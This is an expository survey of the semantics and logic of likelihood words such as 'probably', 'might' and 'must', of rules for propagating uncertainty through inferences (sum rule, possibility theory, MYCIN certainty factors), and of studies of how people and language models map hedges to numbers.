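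So far this is only a striking counterexample to the last inference in the table, and English speakers have no trouble with it. It becomes a paradox when "probably" gives way to plain belief. Three principles seem reasonable:

- A person may believe any claim whose probability is high enough, say above 0.99.
- A person who believes several claims may believe their conjunction.
- Nobody should believe a contradiction.

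In the lottery, someone who follows the first two principles believes that each ticket will lose, and therefore that all of them will, but also believes that one will win. Raising the level t doesn't help unless it reaches 1, because any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets recreates the problem. At a level of 1, people would be entitled to believe very little. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who devised the paradox, gave up the principle about conjunctions and mocked attachment to it as "conjunctivitis". Hasan and colleagues use that name for the invalid inference from two separate "probably" claims to their conjunction.

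The lottery is also a problem for a threshold for "must". If "must" requires a probability of only 0.95, then "ticket 17 must lose" is true, although most people would hesitate to say it before the draw. Two "must" claims could also each meet the threshold while their conjunction falls below it, yet "the seal must have failed and the pipe must be sound" seems to imply that the two must be true together. Yalcin's rule for "must" avoids both results because it requires A to hold at every live alternative. For "must", the older box and diamond look better than a threshold, even if one accepts a threshold for "probably".

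### Thresholds that move

Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells showed in 1998 that the probability at which people accept "probably" depends on the other possible outcomes. *Talking about probability* (2015) tested this with 425 participants and a fictitious game show. Two to five candidates earned balls for correct answers, and the host drew one of 100 balls to pick the winner. Participants judged "The winner is probably candidate A" for different numbers of A's balls, with the other balls split as evenly as possible among the rivals. When A had 40 balls, participants accepted the sentence more often as the number of rivals increased.

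A simple explanation is that "probably" means "more likely than an equal share", which puts the threshold at 1/n for n candidates. *Talking about probability* instead proposes a threshold based on how useful the word is to a listener. A listener who has heard nothing gives A a probability of 1/n on average. One who hears "probably A" and takes the threshold to be t gives A an average probability of t + (1 − t)/n. With four candidates and a threshold of 0.4, this is 0.55. The best threshold is the one that, on average, does most to raise the listener's confidence towards the speaker's, and it falls as n grows. Predictions from near-optimal thresholds correlated with the judgments at 0.94, against 0.88 for the equal-share rule. Both fit well, and the study covered only one kind of scenario, so the evidence that the threshold changes with the number of candidates is stronger than the evidence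 for this particular formula.

Defenders can reply that they should expect the shift if "likely" works like "tall", since a tall child is shorter than a tall basketball player. I don't think this reply is ad hoc, but it complicates the logic.

If "probably A" is acceptable at 0.4, then "probably not A" is also acceptable, at 0.6, so "probably A" no longer implies "it is not probable that not-A". The patterns with "and", "or" and "if" hold under any fixed threshold but can fail if the threshold changes partway through. Suppose five candidates enter a draw with 100 balls, of which A has 40 and B has 5. "A will probably win" may be acceptable as an answer to "who will win?" If the question then becomes whether the winner will be one of A and B, there are only two alternatives, and "A or B will probably win" may be unacceptable at 0.45. Test questions with "probably" therefore have definite answers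 only if the standard stays the same throughout.

### What "likely A or B" suggests

Suppose Mary is certain not to get a job and Sue is likely to get it. On the threshold account, "it is likely that we will hire Mary or Sue" is true, but it is a strange thing to say because it suggests that Mary has a chance. Santorio and Romoli treat this suggestion as an implicature, something hearers infer beyond the literal meaning. Their main evidence is that such suggestions disappear under negation. "It is not possible that we will hire Mary or Sue" means that neither can be hired. If the suggestion were part of the literal meaning, the sentence would mean only that at least one of them can't be hired.

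The standard derivation assumes that speakers make the strongest statement they truthfully can. A hearer therefore concludes that "likely Mary" and "likely Sue" are both false, so each must contribute something to the probability of "Mary or Sue". But the derivation also predicts inferences that hearers don't make. If someone removes some cards from a deck and says, "It is likely that you will draw a spade or a number," a hearer would infer that both are possible, but not that a number is unlikely.

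Santorio and Romoli solve this by comparing probabilities at a level that can be higher than the standard for "likely". On their analysis, the strengthened sentence is true if some level above that standard is higher than both the probability of A and the probability of B, but no higher than the probability of "A or B". Suppose the standard is 0.5, and the probability is 0.3 for a spade, 0.7 for a number and 0.8 for "a spade or a number". A level of 0.75 meets the condition, so each option must be possible, since neither alone accounts for the 0.8. A number is still likely, because 0.7 is above the standard.

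The inference from "probably A" to "probably (A or B)" is valid, but someone who rejects it may understand the probabilities and be objecting to the implicature that B is possible.

### Describing a credence or expressing one

Yalcin argues that "probably" places a condition on a state of information, rather than describing the speaker's credence (their degree of confidence in a claim) or evidence. The argument uses sentences such as "Suppose it is not raining and it is likely that it is raining", which sound incoherent. If "likely" described someone's credence or evidence, the sentence would be coherent, because we can suppose that it isn't raining but that someone's evidence makes rain likely. On Yalcin's account, it is incoherent because no single state of information can both accept that it isn't raining and give rain a probability above one half. For "might", Yalcin suggests that speakers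 express that a claim is compatible with their state of mind, without asserting a proposition about that state.

"Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" is a difficulty for this view because it sounds like a report of research. Yalcin replies that in some conversations people try to keep their assumptions in line with what experts know. They then judge a "may" claim by whether it fits the experts' information, so the claim seems to convey a fact about that information.

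Charlow (2018), in *Grading Modal Judgment*, gives a further reason to doubt that "might" and "must" claims are ordinary propositions. If "it must be raining, but it isn't" and "it may be raining, but maybe it can't be" are both contradictory, then the same worlds are live at each of a person's live worlds. That makes "might A" true at all of them or at none, so a coherent person has to give it a probability of 1 or 0. The same goes for "must A". But people seem to be unsure about such claims, for instance when they ask whether a president might be impeached.

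Moss's rule for "probably" allows for this uncertainty. It adds up the probabilities of the answers to some relevant question that would lead a person to accept the embedded claim, and requires the total to be above 0.5. Suppose an unopened inspection report has a 60% chance of proving that the seal failed and a 40% chance of leaving the matter undecided. Someone can then think that the seal probably must have failed without thinking that it must have. For claims without modal words, the rule amounts to the ordinary threshold. Charlow objects that Moss replaces a credence in the modal claim with a credence in something else. In Charlow's own model, people have credences in modal claims directly.

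These disputes barely affect the table of inferences. If likelihood sentences express states of mind, an inference is valid when every state of information that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. Neth uses this definition. The proofs still work because they concern the probabilities within a single state.

### Fitting thresholds to people's judgments

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, put threshold rules into LaBToM, a working model of how people judge sentences about someone else's beliefs. In their experiment, participants watched animations of a player searching boxes for keys in a maze. One group wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key", and other groups rated how likely selected sentences were to be true.

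LaBToM works in three steps. A small language model, LLaMa 3.1 8B, translates each sentence into a formula. A second component infers what the player probably believes from the player's moves, assuming that the player acts more or less rationally. LaBToM then checks whether the probability that the player gives to the claim reaches the threshold for the word in question. The researchers chose the thresholds that best fitted people's ratings:

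| Expression | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|
| could, might | 0.20 |
| may | 0.30 |
| likely | 0.70 |
| believes | 0.75 |
| should | 0.80 |
| must, certain | 0.95 |

LaBToM's scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.76, or 0.81 with hand-checked translations. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player always knew where the keys were. This is good evidence for combining threshold rules with reasoning about behaviour, but weaker evidence for the individual thresholds, because the researchers fitted them to the same ratings and the puzzles had only two or three boxes. With six equally likely boxes, each has a probability of about 0.17, so a threshold of 0.20 for "might" would make "the key might be in box 1" false, and likewise for every other box, even though the key is certainly in one of them.

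With the fitted thresholds, "must A" and "might not A" can also both be false, although in standard modal logic one of them has to be true. If A has a probability of 0.9, "must A" is false because its threshold is 0.95, and "might not A" is false because the probability of not-A is 0.1, below the 0.20 threshold for "might". The lottery problem arises again for "believes". Someone who gives each of five boxes a 20% chance of holding the key counts as believing, of every box, that the key isn't there. LaBToM counts such a belief as knowledge whenever it is true. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs to account for justification in knowledge claims and let thresholds adapt to context.

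They also gave the task to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two non-reasoning models from 2024. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with people's when it was given images, a written account of the player's moves and examples of human ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23 at best, even with full videos. GPT-4o often gave ratings of 0.8 or more to statements that people found quite unlikely, and it did worse on statements about the player's initial beliefs (0.41) than on those about current beliefs (0.59). These low scores do not show that either model misunderstood "likely" or "might", because a model must first follow the maze and work out what the player has seen.

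## How much certainty a conclusion inherits from its premises

A clinic expects a delivery of vaccine by noon. The vaccine will arrive on time if and only if the order went through, the warehouse has stock, the van starts, the road is open and the cold box works. Each of these five premises is 90% certain. How certain should the clinic be that the vaccine will arrive by noon?

The answer depends on how the failures overlap. Imagine ten equally likely mornings, with each of the five things going wrong on exactly one of them. If they go wrong on five different mornings, the vaccine arrives on the other five, so the probability that it arrives is 50%. If they all go wrong on the same morning, perhaps because of a storm, the vaccine arrives on the other nine, and the probability is 90%. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability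 that the vaccine arrives is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Each figure corresponds to a rule for propagation:

- The sum rule gives the guaranteed minimum, 50%.
- Multiplication gives 59%, on the assumption that the premises are independent.
- The weakest-link rule, on which a conclusion is as certain as its least certain premise, gives 90%.

If the vaccine could also reach the clinic by another route, its probability could be higher than any of these.

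### The sum rule

A claim's improbability is 1 minus its probability. According to the sum rule, the improbability of a valid inference's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' improbabilities:

1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ))

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966 and describes the logic of uncertain premises that Ernest Adams developed from it. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves it in four steps:

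1. If A implies C, then C is at least as probable as A.
2. Several premises amount to one long conjunction, so the conclusion is at least as probable as that conjunction.
3. "A and B" is false only where A is false or B is false. Adding the two improbabilities covers all those worlds and counts any overlap twice, so the improbability of "A and B" is at most the sum.
4. Repeating the third step extends the result to any number of premises.

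Edgington illustrates the third step with a matchbox one unit long and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long. End to end the matches would measure 1.7 units, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7 and at most 0.8. If each match stands for the worlds where a claim is true, the length of the overlap represents the probability that both claims are true.

The rule covers any inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, even if logical form alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Mary has a 90% chance of a higher test mark than John, and John has an 80% chance of a higher mark than Sue. Mary then has at least a 70% chance of a higher mark than Sue. But if these are instead the chances of Mary beating John at tennis and John beating Sue, they set no minimum on Mary's chance of beating Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

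Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that when a conclusion depends on every one of its premises, its improbability can be as high as the sum of theirs, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. Ten such premises at 90% each have improbabilities that sum to 1, so the conclusion's probability could be 0. In some inferences, such as that from "p or q" and "if p then q" to q, with the material conditional, the improbabilities always add up in full. The first premise is false only where p is false and the second only where p is true, so they are never false together. If their probabilities are 6/7 and 5/7, the probability of q is exactly 4/7.

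### Premises to spare

Real arguments often contain more support than they need. In an example from Adams and Levine, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" follows from the answers but would be a rash conclusion, since a few people may have answered wrongly. "At least 600 are Democrats" seems much safer.

A refined sum rule explains why. It multiplies each premise's improbability by a weight before adding. The weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that contains the premise and whose removal breaks the inference, counting only groups where removing just some of the members would not break it. A premise that belongs to no such group has a weight of zero. "At least 600" still follows if any 29 of the 629 answers are removed, but not if 30 are, so each answer has a weight of 1/30. If each answer has a 1% chance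 of being wrong, the conclusion's improbability is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 0.21. "Exactly 629" depends on all 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1. Their improbabilities add up to 10, and since an improbability can never exceed 1, the rule gives this conclusion no guarantee.

These bounds hold no matter how the errors are related. Statisticians would usually assume that the errors are independent, but Adams and Levine regard that as an inductive assumption, which cannot be derived from logic. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is deductively sound but its justification depends on the errors being independent.

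Suppose a birdwatcher has three sightings of each of 100 species in a reserve. Each sighting has a 90% chance of being correct, and one correct sighting is enough to show that a species lives there. If errors are independent, the probability that all three sightings of a species are mistaken is 0.001, and the probability that all 100 species live there is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. But if the three sightings of a species tend to be mistaken together, the probability that all 100 live there could be zero.

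### Conjunctions and uncertain conditionals

The probability that two claims are both true, P(A and B), is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). If each claim has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is between 0.4 and 0.7, and it is 0.49 if the claims are independent. Any formula that uses only the two probabilities must either give limits like these or assume something about how the claims are related.

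Modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and A to B, also leaves a range when the conditional is uncertain. In the pump example from the start, let A be "the seal has failed", with a probability of 0.7, and B be "the water is contaminated", with a probability of 0.8 given A. Then:

P(B) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × P(B given not-A)

The premises do not determine the last term. P(B) is 0.56 if a sound seal always keeps the water clean, and 0.86 if the water is always contaminated even with a sound seal. If the 0.8 is instead the probability of the textbook conditional, P(B) can range from 0.5 to 0.8. The minimum follows from the sum rule, and the maximum is 0.8 because this conditional is true whenever B is.

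A further step tends to widen the range. If C has a probability of 0.8 given B, and nothing else about C is known, its probability can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.89. Adding premises can make the conclusion less precise even when every premise has an exact probability. Gilio found this effect in inferences with three or more premises, and Wallmann and Kleiter study it in *Degradation in Probability Logic*.

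In the vaccine example, the step from the premises to the conclusion was certain. If the five conditions might not be enough, the clinic can add "these conditions are enough" as a sixth uncertain premise. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* argues that one can in principle move all of an argument's uncertainty into its premises this way, though the result no longer resembles how people argue.

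### The case for the weakest link

If certainty is treated as probability, the weakest-link rule looks optimistic, because it gives a conjunction the highest value that the probabilities of its parts allow. The rule's best defence is that certainty need not be probability. Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, provides an alternative.

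The theory gives each possible world a plausibility from 0 to 1. *The Possibilistic Horn Non-Clausal Knowledge Bases* (2021) explains that 0 means the world is impossible and 1 means that nothing prevents it from being the actual one. At least one world has a plausibility of 1, and the numbers need not add up to anything in particular. Two definitions follow:

- The possibility of A is the plausibility of the most plausible world where A is true.
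- The certainty (or necessity) of A is 1 minus the possibility of not-A.

If the seal-world in the leaking tank example has a plausibility of 1, the pipe-world 0.6 and the valve-world 0.3, then "it isn't the pipe" has a certainty of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and "it isn't the valve" has a certainty of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. "It is neither the pipe nor the valve" is false in both the pipe-world and the valve-world. The pipe-world is the more plausible of these, so the certainty is again 0.4, the lower of the two. The certainty of "A and B" is always the lower of the certainties of A and B, because "A and B" is false in every world where A or B is false, and the most plausible of those worlds determines its certainty.

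In possibility theory, a claim and its negation can both have a certainty of zero, which represents complete ignorance. Probability has no such state, since a lower probability for a claim always means a higher one for its negation. *Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic* (2013) also distinguishes these degrees of certainty from the degrees of truth in fuzzy logic, which deals with vague claims. Fuzzy logic gives "A or B" the higher of the values of A and B, but in possibility theory "the seal has failed or it hasn't" is completely certain even when both halves have a certainty of zero.

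Possibilistic logic attaches these certainties to formulas. In the notation of *Semantics for Possibilistic Disjunctive Programs* (2011), a formula with weight 0.9 is certain to a degree of at least 0.9. If A has weight 0.9 and "if A then B" has weight 0.7, then B has weight 0.7, because B is true whenever both premises are, and their conjunction has the lower of their weights. When several proofs lead to the same conclusion, each gives it the weight of its lowest-weighted premise, and the conclusion takes the highest of these. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) adapts possibilistic logic to a logic that tolerates contradictions. It proves that a conclusion's weight, if above zero, is the lowest certainty the conclusion has under any assignment of plausibilities that fits the premises.

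Suppose each premise in the vaccine example has a weight of 0.9. Any world where a premise fails can then have a plausibility of at most 0.1. *Possibilistic Answer Set Programming Revisited* (2012) describes the usual next step, giving every world the highest plausibility that the premises allow. Every world where a premise fails then gets 0.1, so the delivery has a certainty of 0.9. A world where all five premises fail is as plausible as one where only the van fails to start.

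Giving a conclusion the certainty of its least certain premise makes sense if certainty measures how far from normal things would have to be for a claim to be false. A conjunction is false if any of its parts is false, so the smallest departure from normal that would falsify a part is also the smallest that would falsify the whole. The rule is also practical because it needs only a ranking of degrees of certainty, not numbers. It can therefore be applied directly to words, so that premises rated "almost certain" and "likely" give a conclusion rated "likely".

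Several philosophers reached similar rules by other routes. Nicholas Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) ranks claims by the reliability of their sources, and a conclusion is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise it needs. John Pollock adopted the weakest-link rule for degrees of justification, partly because deduction from many well-supported premises would otherwise be of little use. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, from 1988, grades disbelief in whole numbers. The firmness of a belief is the lowest grade of disbelief among the possible worlds where the belief is false, so a conjunction is only as firm as its less firm part.

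### Lotteries and prefaces

The lottery is the clearest case in which the weakest-link rule and probability give different results. Suppose "ticket n will lose" had a certainty above zero for each of 1,000 tickets. By the rule, "all the tickets will lose" would have the lowest of those certainties, which is also above zero. But anyone who is sure that one ticket will win must give that conclusion a certainty of zero. Possibility theory avoids the paradox by giving at least one of the statements "ticket n will lose" a certainty of zero. In a fair lottery, it gives all of them a certainty of zero, although each has a probability of 99.9%. Pollock likewise held that the arguments that individual tickets will lose defeat one another, so nobody is justified in concluding that a given ticket will lose.

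This is consistent, but it ignores the number of tickets in the draw, which matters to anyone buying one. "My ticket will lose" has a certainty of zero in a fair draw whether there are two tickets or a million.

The preface paradox, which Edgington mentions alongside the lottery, seems harder for the weakest-link rule to handle. An author believes every statement in their book but is sure it contains a mistake. If the book has 300 statements, each 99% likely to be true, and errors are independent, the chance that it has no mistakes is about 5%. The weakest-link rule gives 99%. Denying all certainty to each statement is less attractive here than in the lottery, because the author has researched each one. Edgington's account fits the case better, because it holds that joining two beliefs reduces certainty only slightly, while joining hundreds can eliminate it.

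### MYCIN's certainty factors

Engineers faced the same choice of rules in the mid-1970s when they built expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed the certainty-factor model for MYCIN, a system for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections. The model became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, as Heckerman (2016) recounts in *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

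An expert attaches a certainty factor from −1 to 1 to each rule, positive if the evidence raises belief in the hypothesis and negative if it lowers it. In Heckerman's example, Dr Watson phones his neighbour Mr Holmes to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Watson is a practical joker, so the rule linking his call to the alarm has a factor of only 0.5. The rule for a call from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons has a factor of 0.9, and the rule linking the alarm to a burglary has a factor of 0.99.

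| Situation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules support one hypothesis | x + y − xy | Both calls support "alarm": 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95 |
| One rule's conclusion is the next rule's evidence | xy | From the calls to "burglary": 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 |
| A rule requires two findings together | the rule's factor times the smaller of the two | Chest pain (0.7) and breathlessness (0.9) suggest a heart attack: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
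| One rule supports a hypothesis and another opposes it | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of their sizes) | 0.8 and −0.5 give 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |

MYCIN therefore took the lowest certainty among the findings that a rule combines, and multiplied certainties along a chain of rules. Its formulas did not quite match its creators' definition of certainty factors. They defined a positive factor as the share of the gap between the current probability and 1 that the evidence closes, and a negative factor as the share of the current probability that the evidence removes. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, shows that these definitions make the order of the evidence matter. Starting from 0.4, a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.82, and a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

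In the 1980s, Heckerman proposed a better interpretation of certainty factors, based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A likelihood ratio λ of at least 1 corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/λ. Watson's 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Multiplying the ratios gives 20, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.95, the same value that MYCIN's formula gives.

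On this reading, 0.94 for burglary means that the calls multiply the odds by about 17, not that there is a 94% chance of burglary. With the full set of probabilities Heckerman supplies for the story, the two calls raise the chance of burglary from 0.01% to only about 0.16%.

### Evidence with a common source or a rival cause

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation. MYCIN applies its formulas whether or not the evidence meets these conditions. Heckerman's example is news reports of thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster. Suppose radio, television and newspaper reports each support the claim with a certainty factor of 0.5. MYCIN's formula raises the combined factor to 0.75 with the second report and 0.875 with the third. If all three repeat one telephone interview, the factor should stay at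 0.5, because the second and third reports add no evidence.

Judea Pearl identified two assumptions behind this kind of mistake. Detachment is the assumption that a reasoner can apply a rule no matter how they came to believe its evidence. Locality is the assumption that they can apply it no matter what else they know. Both assumptions are safe in strict logic. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't meet, and no further information changes that. But the assumptions often fail when a rule is uncertain.

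Suppose Holmes, after the two calls, hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The report makes it more likely that the alarm is sounding, so a chain of certainty factors raises the factor for burglary from 0.94 to about 0.99. But the earthquake explains the alarm, so burglary should become less likely. With Heckerman's probabilities, the chance that the alarm is sounding rises from 17% to 73%, while the chance of burglary falls from 0.16% to 0.06%. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary doesn't solve this, because the rule would also lower the chance of burglary when nobody had reported an alarm.

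*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) gives a simpler case. An urn holds either one white ball and two black ones or two white and one black, and someone draws two balls without putting the first back. If the first ball is black, a second black ball proves that the urn held two black balls. If the first is white, a black second ball only brings the two possibilities back to even odds. No single number can express how strongly "the second ball is black" supports the two-black urn, because that depends on the first draw.

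In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Pearl describes both the computational merits and the semantic deficiencies of systems of local rules. As a remedy, Heckerman recommends the belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts directly affect the probabilities of others. A full joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of facts. For the six yes-or-no facts in Holmes's story, that requires 63 numbers, but the network needs only 12 because its missing arrows encode independence assumptions. However, somebody has to decide which arrows to leave out, and exact calculation can still take exponentially long in densely connected networks.

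### Confidence in formal proofs

Later systems keep more of the information that MYCIN's formulas discard. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes GK, a theorem prover rather than a language model. GK attaches confidences to facts and rules. If "Tweety is a bird" has a confidence of 0.8 and "birds fly" has a confidence of 0.9, a proof that Tweety flies has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

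GK records which premises each proof uses. Suppose two proofs share a premise with confidence 0.8, and each uses a different rule with confidence 0.9. Each proof then has confidence 0.72. Treating the proofs as independent would give a 92% chance that at least one works, but the chance can't exceed 80% because both need the shared premise. Counting that premise once gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 79%.

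GK also resolves conflicts before passing support on. Suppose the evidence for and against "a is a bird" is equally strong, at 0.5 each. A prover that checks for opposing evidence only at the end gives "a flies" a support of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. GK cancels the two sides against each other at the earlier step and gives "a flies" no support. It reports this as ignorance rather than a low probability, and has a separate category for conflict.

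GK cannot detect whether two inputs have a common origin. If someone enters the same uncertain statement twice, GK treats the copies as independent sources, so the Chernobyl problem recurs unless whoever writes the inputs prevents it. Tammet stresses that the results measure how much support the proofs provide, not the probability that a conclusion is true.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply a different calculus to the arguments that engineers write to show that a system is safe. They divide each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With their usual settings, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while 89 favourable and 9 unfavourable give 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Both opinions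 correspond to an expected probability of 0.9, but the second is based on far more evidence. To pass confidence from a premise to a conclusion, the assessor has to say how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and how likely it is if the premise is false. The second of these is the number missing from modus ponens. To combine several pieces of evidence, the assessor chooses one formula for independent sources and another for dependent ones.

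### What a chain of "likely" leaves open

The methods differ in what someone has to supply and in how much calculation they take:

| Method | Inputs | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Each premise's probability | One addition per premise |
| Sum rule with weights | The same, and which groups of premises the conclusion depends on | Finding the groups can take exponentially long |
| Multiplication | Each premise's probability, and independence | One multiplication per premise |
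| Weakest link | An order among the premises | One comparison per premise |
| Certainty factors | One number per rule, and conditional independence | A few operations per rule |
| Belief network | Conditional probabilities, and a diagram of dependences | Quick for sparse networks, exponential at worst |

Premises qualified only by words such as "likely" guarantee very little certainty in a conclusion. Suppose A is likely, and B is likely if A is true. If "likely" means 0.7 in both places, the threshold Ying and colleagues fitted to people's judgments, B has a probability between 0.49 and 0.79. If it means 0.9, B has a probability between 0.81 and 0.91. Only the second reading guarantees that B is more likely than not. In a longer chain, where the first claim is 90% likely and each later claim is 90% likely given the one before, the guaranteed probability falls below one half at the seventh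 claim.

These difficulties don't arise when only the first claim in a chain is uncertain, because if the conditionals that follow are certain, the conclusion is at least as probable as that claim. When a second claim is also only "likely", the weakest-link rule still rates the conclusion "likely", but its probability could fall anywhere in a range that depends on the exact probabilities and how the claims are related. Question writers can get a definite answer by stating the numbers and whether the claims are independent. They can also ask whether the conclusion must be likely, and on the threshold account the answer is no.

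## Whether models give likelihood words distinct meanings

The certainty that a chain of "likely" claims guarantees depends on what probability "likely" stands for, and people differ about that. Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, ran into this problem in 1951 after the agency warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but the colleagues who had approved the sentence had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

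### How people read the words

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed tying a few phrases to fixed ranges. Later surveys asked people for their own numbers instead. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, quote one by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider that covers 16 phrases. Nine of them appear here beside Kent's figures:

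| Phrase | Kent's scale | Survey median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 95% (90–98) |
| highly likely | – | 90% (80–95) |
| probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 70% (60–75) |
| likely | – | 70% (65–75) |
| about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 50% (50–50) |
| probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 25% (15–30) |
| unlikely | – | 20% (10–30) |
| improbable | – | 10% (5–22) |
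| almost no chance (Kent: "almost certainly not") | 7%, give or take 5 | 2% (1–5) |

The medians are close to Kent's figures, but individual answers vary a good deal. The medians are also typical values rather than thresholds. On the threshold account, a claim with a probability of 0.95 counts as "likely", but a speaker who knew that probability would normally choose a stronger word, so people who hear "likely" think of something nearer 70%.

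"Possible" is the hardest likelihood word to match to a probability. Kent kept it off his scale and reserved it for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of likelihood expressions in 1990. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that Mosteller and Youtz found some people put "possible" near 0% and others near 50%. That is roughly what one would expect if the word only rules out impossibility, as the diamond of modal logic does, and hearers have to guess the rest.

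The numbers people assign to hedges also differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues showed hedged answers to native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher numbers than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest hedges lower ones. Only seven to ten people rated the answers in each language, and GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each, so part of the difference may come from the phrases it chose rather than from how people read them. Even so, English medians may not be reliable for interpreting a model's hedges in Japanese.

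### Models as readers

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what number each of 11 expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain", stood for. The models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, ten GPT models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, two Gemma 4 models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Under one prompt, the model replied with only a whole number from 0 to 100, and under another it also gave a reason of three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times for each expression.

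Neither prompt is a clean test of reasoning mode. The paper doesn't report settings for the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5, so these models may have used hidden reasoning before answering. The prompt that asked for a reason listed the number first, so a model that filled in the fields in order produced its number before its explanation.

On average, the models ranked the 11 expressions in the same order as people did. They placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models placed at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. The human average of 37 is not a very meaningful target, though, because many people place the word near 0 and many others near 50.

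Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to give somewhat higher numbers than people. There is only weak evidence that this bias is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", although the abstract highlights them. Under the number-only prompt, the models overrated negative words by about 2 points more than positive ones, which was borderline statistically significant. The difference was not significant when the models also gave reasons.

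The models rated opposite words more consistently than people did. If "unlikely" means "probably not" and "likely" means "probably", the percentages assigned to the two words should add up to 100. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, and people's to 85. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are about 91 for models and 84 for people. People seem to treat the negative word as the more extreme of the pair, and models do so less.

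Petridis and colleagues infer that when a model calls a side effect "unlikely", readers will assume a lower risk than the model estimated. This follows only if the model uses the word for the same probabilities it gives when asked what the word means, and a test that only has models convert words to numbers cannot establish that.

Asking for a reason usually made a model's ten answers more alike, but it brought the models' answers no closer to people's and made the models differ more from one another. With this request, GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and at least once 90%. GPT-OSS-20B also gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% in one trial, because it had assessed how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing. Several larger models that had been consistent on nearly every word, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent about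 "possible". People also disagree about that word, so the more varied answers may be more accurate.

In a further test, the researchers had each model convert numbers to words and back. They drew 30 numbers at random between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase that fitted each one. In a separate query, they asked what number that phrase stood for. They did this five times per number and averaged the distance between the starting number and the number the model gave back.

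A model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would miss by 25 points on average. If a model uses only k different numbers, its average error is at least about 25/k points. Fifteen numbers, for instance, divide the scale into stretches about 6.7 points wide, and the average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, or 1.7 points.

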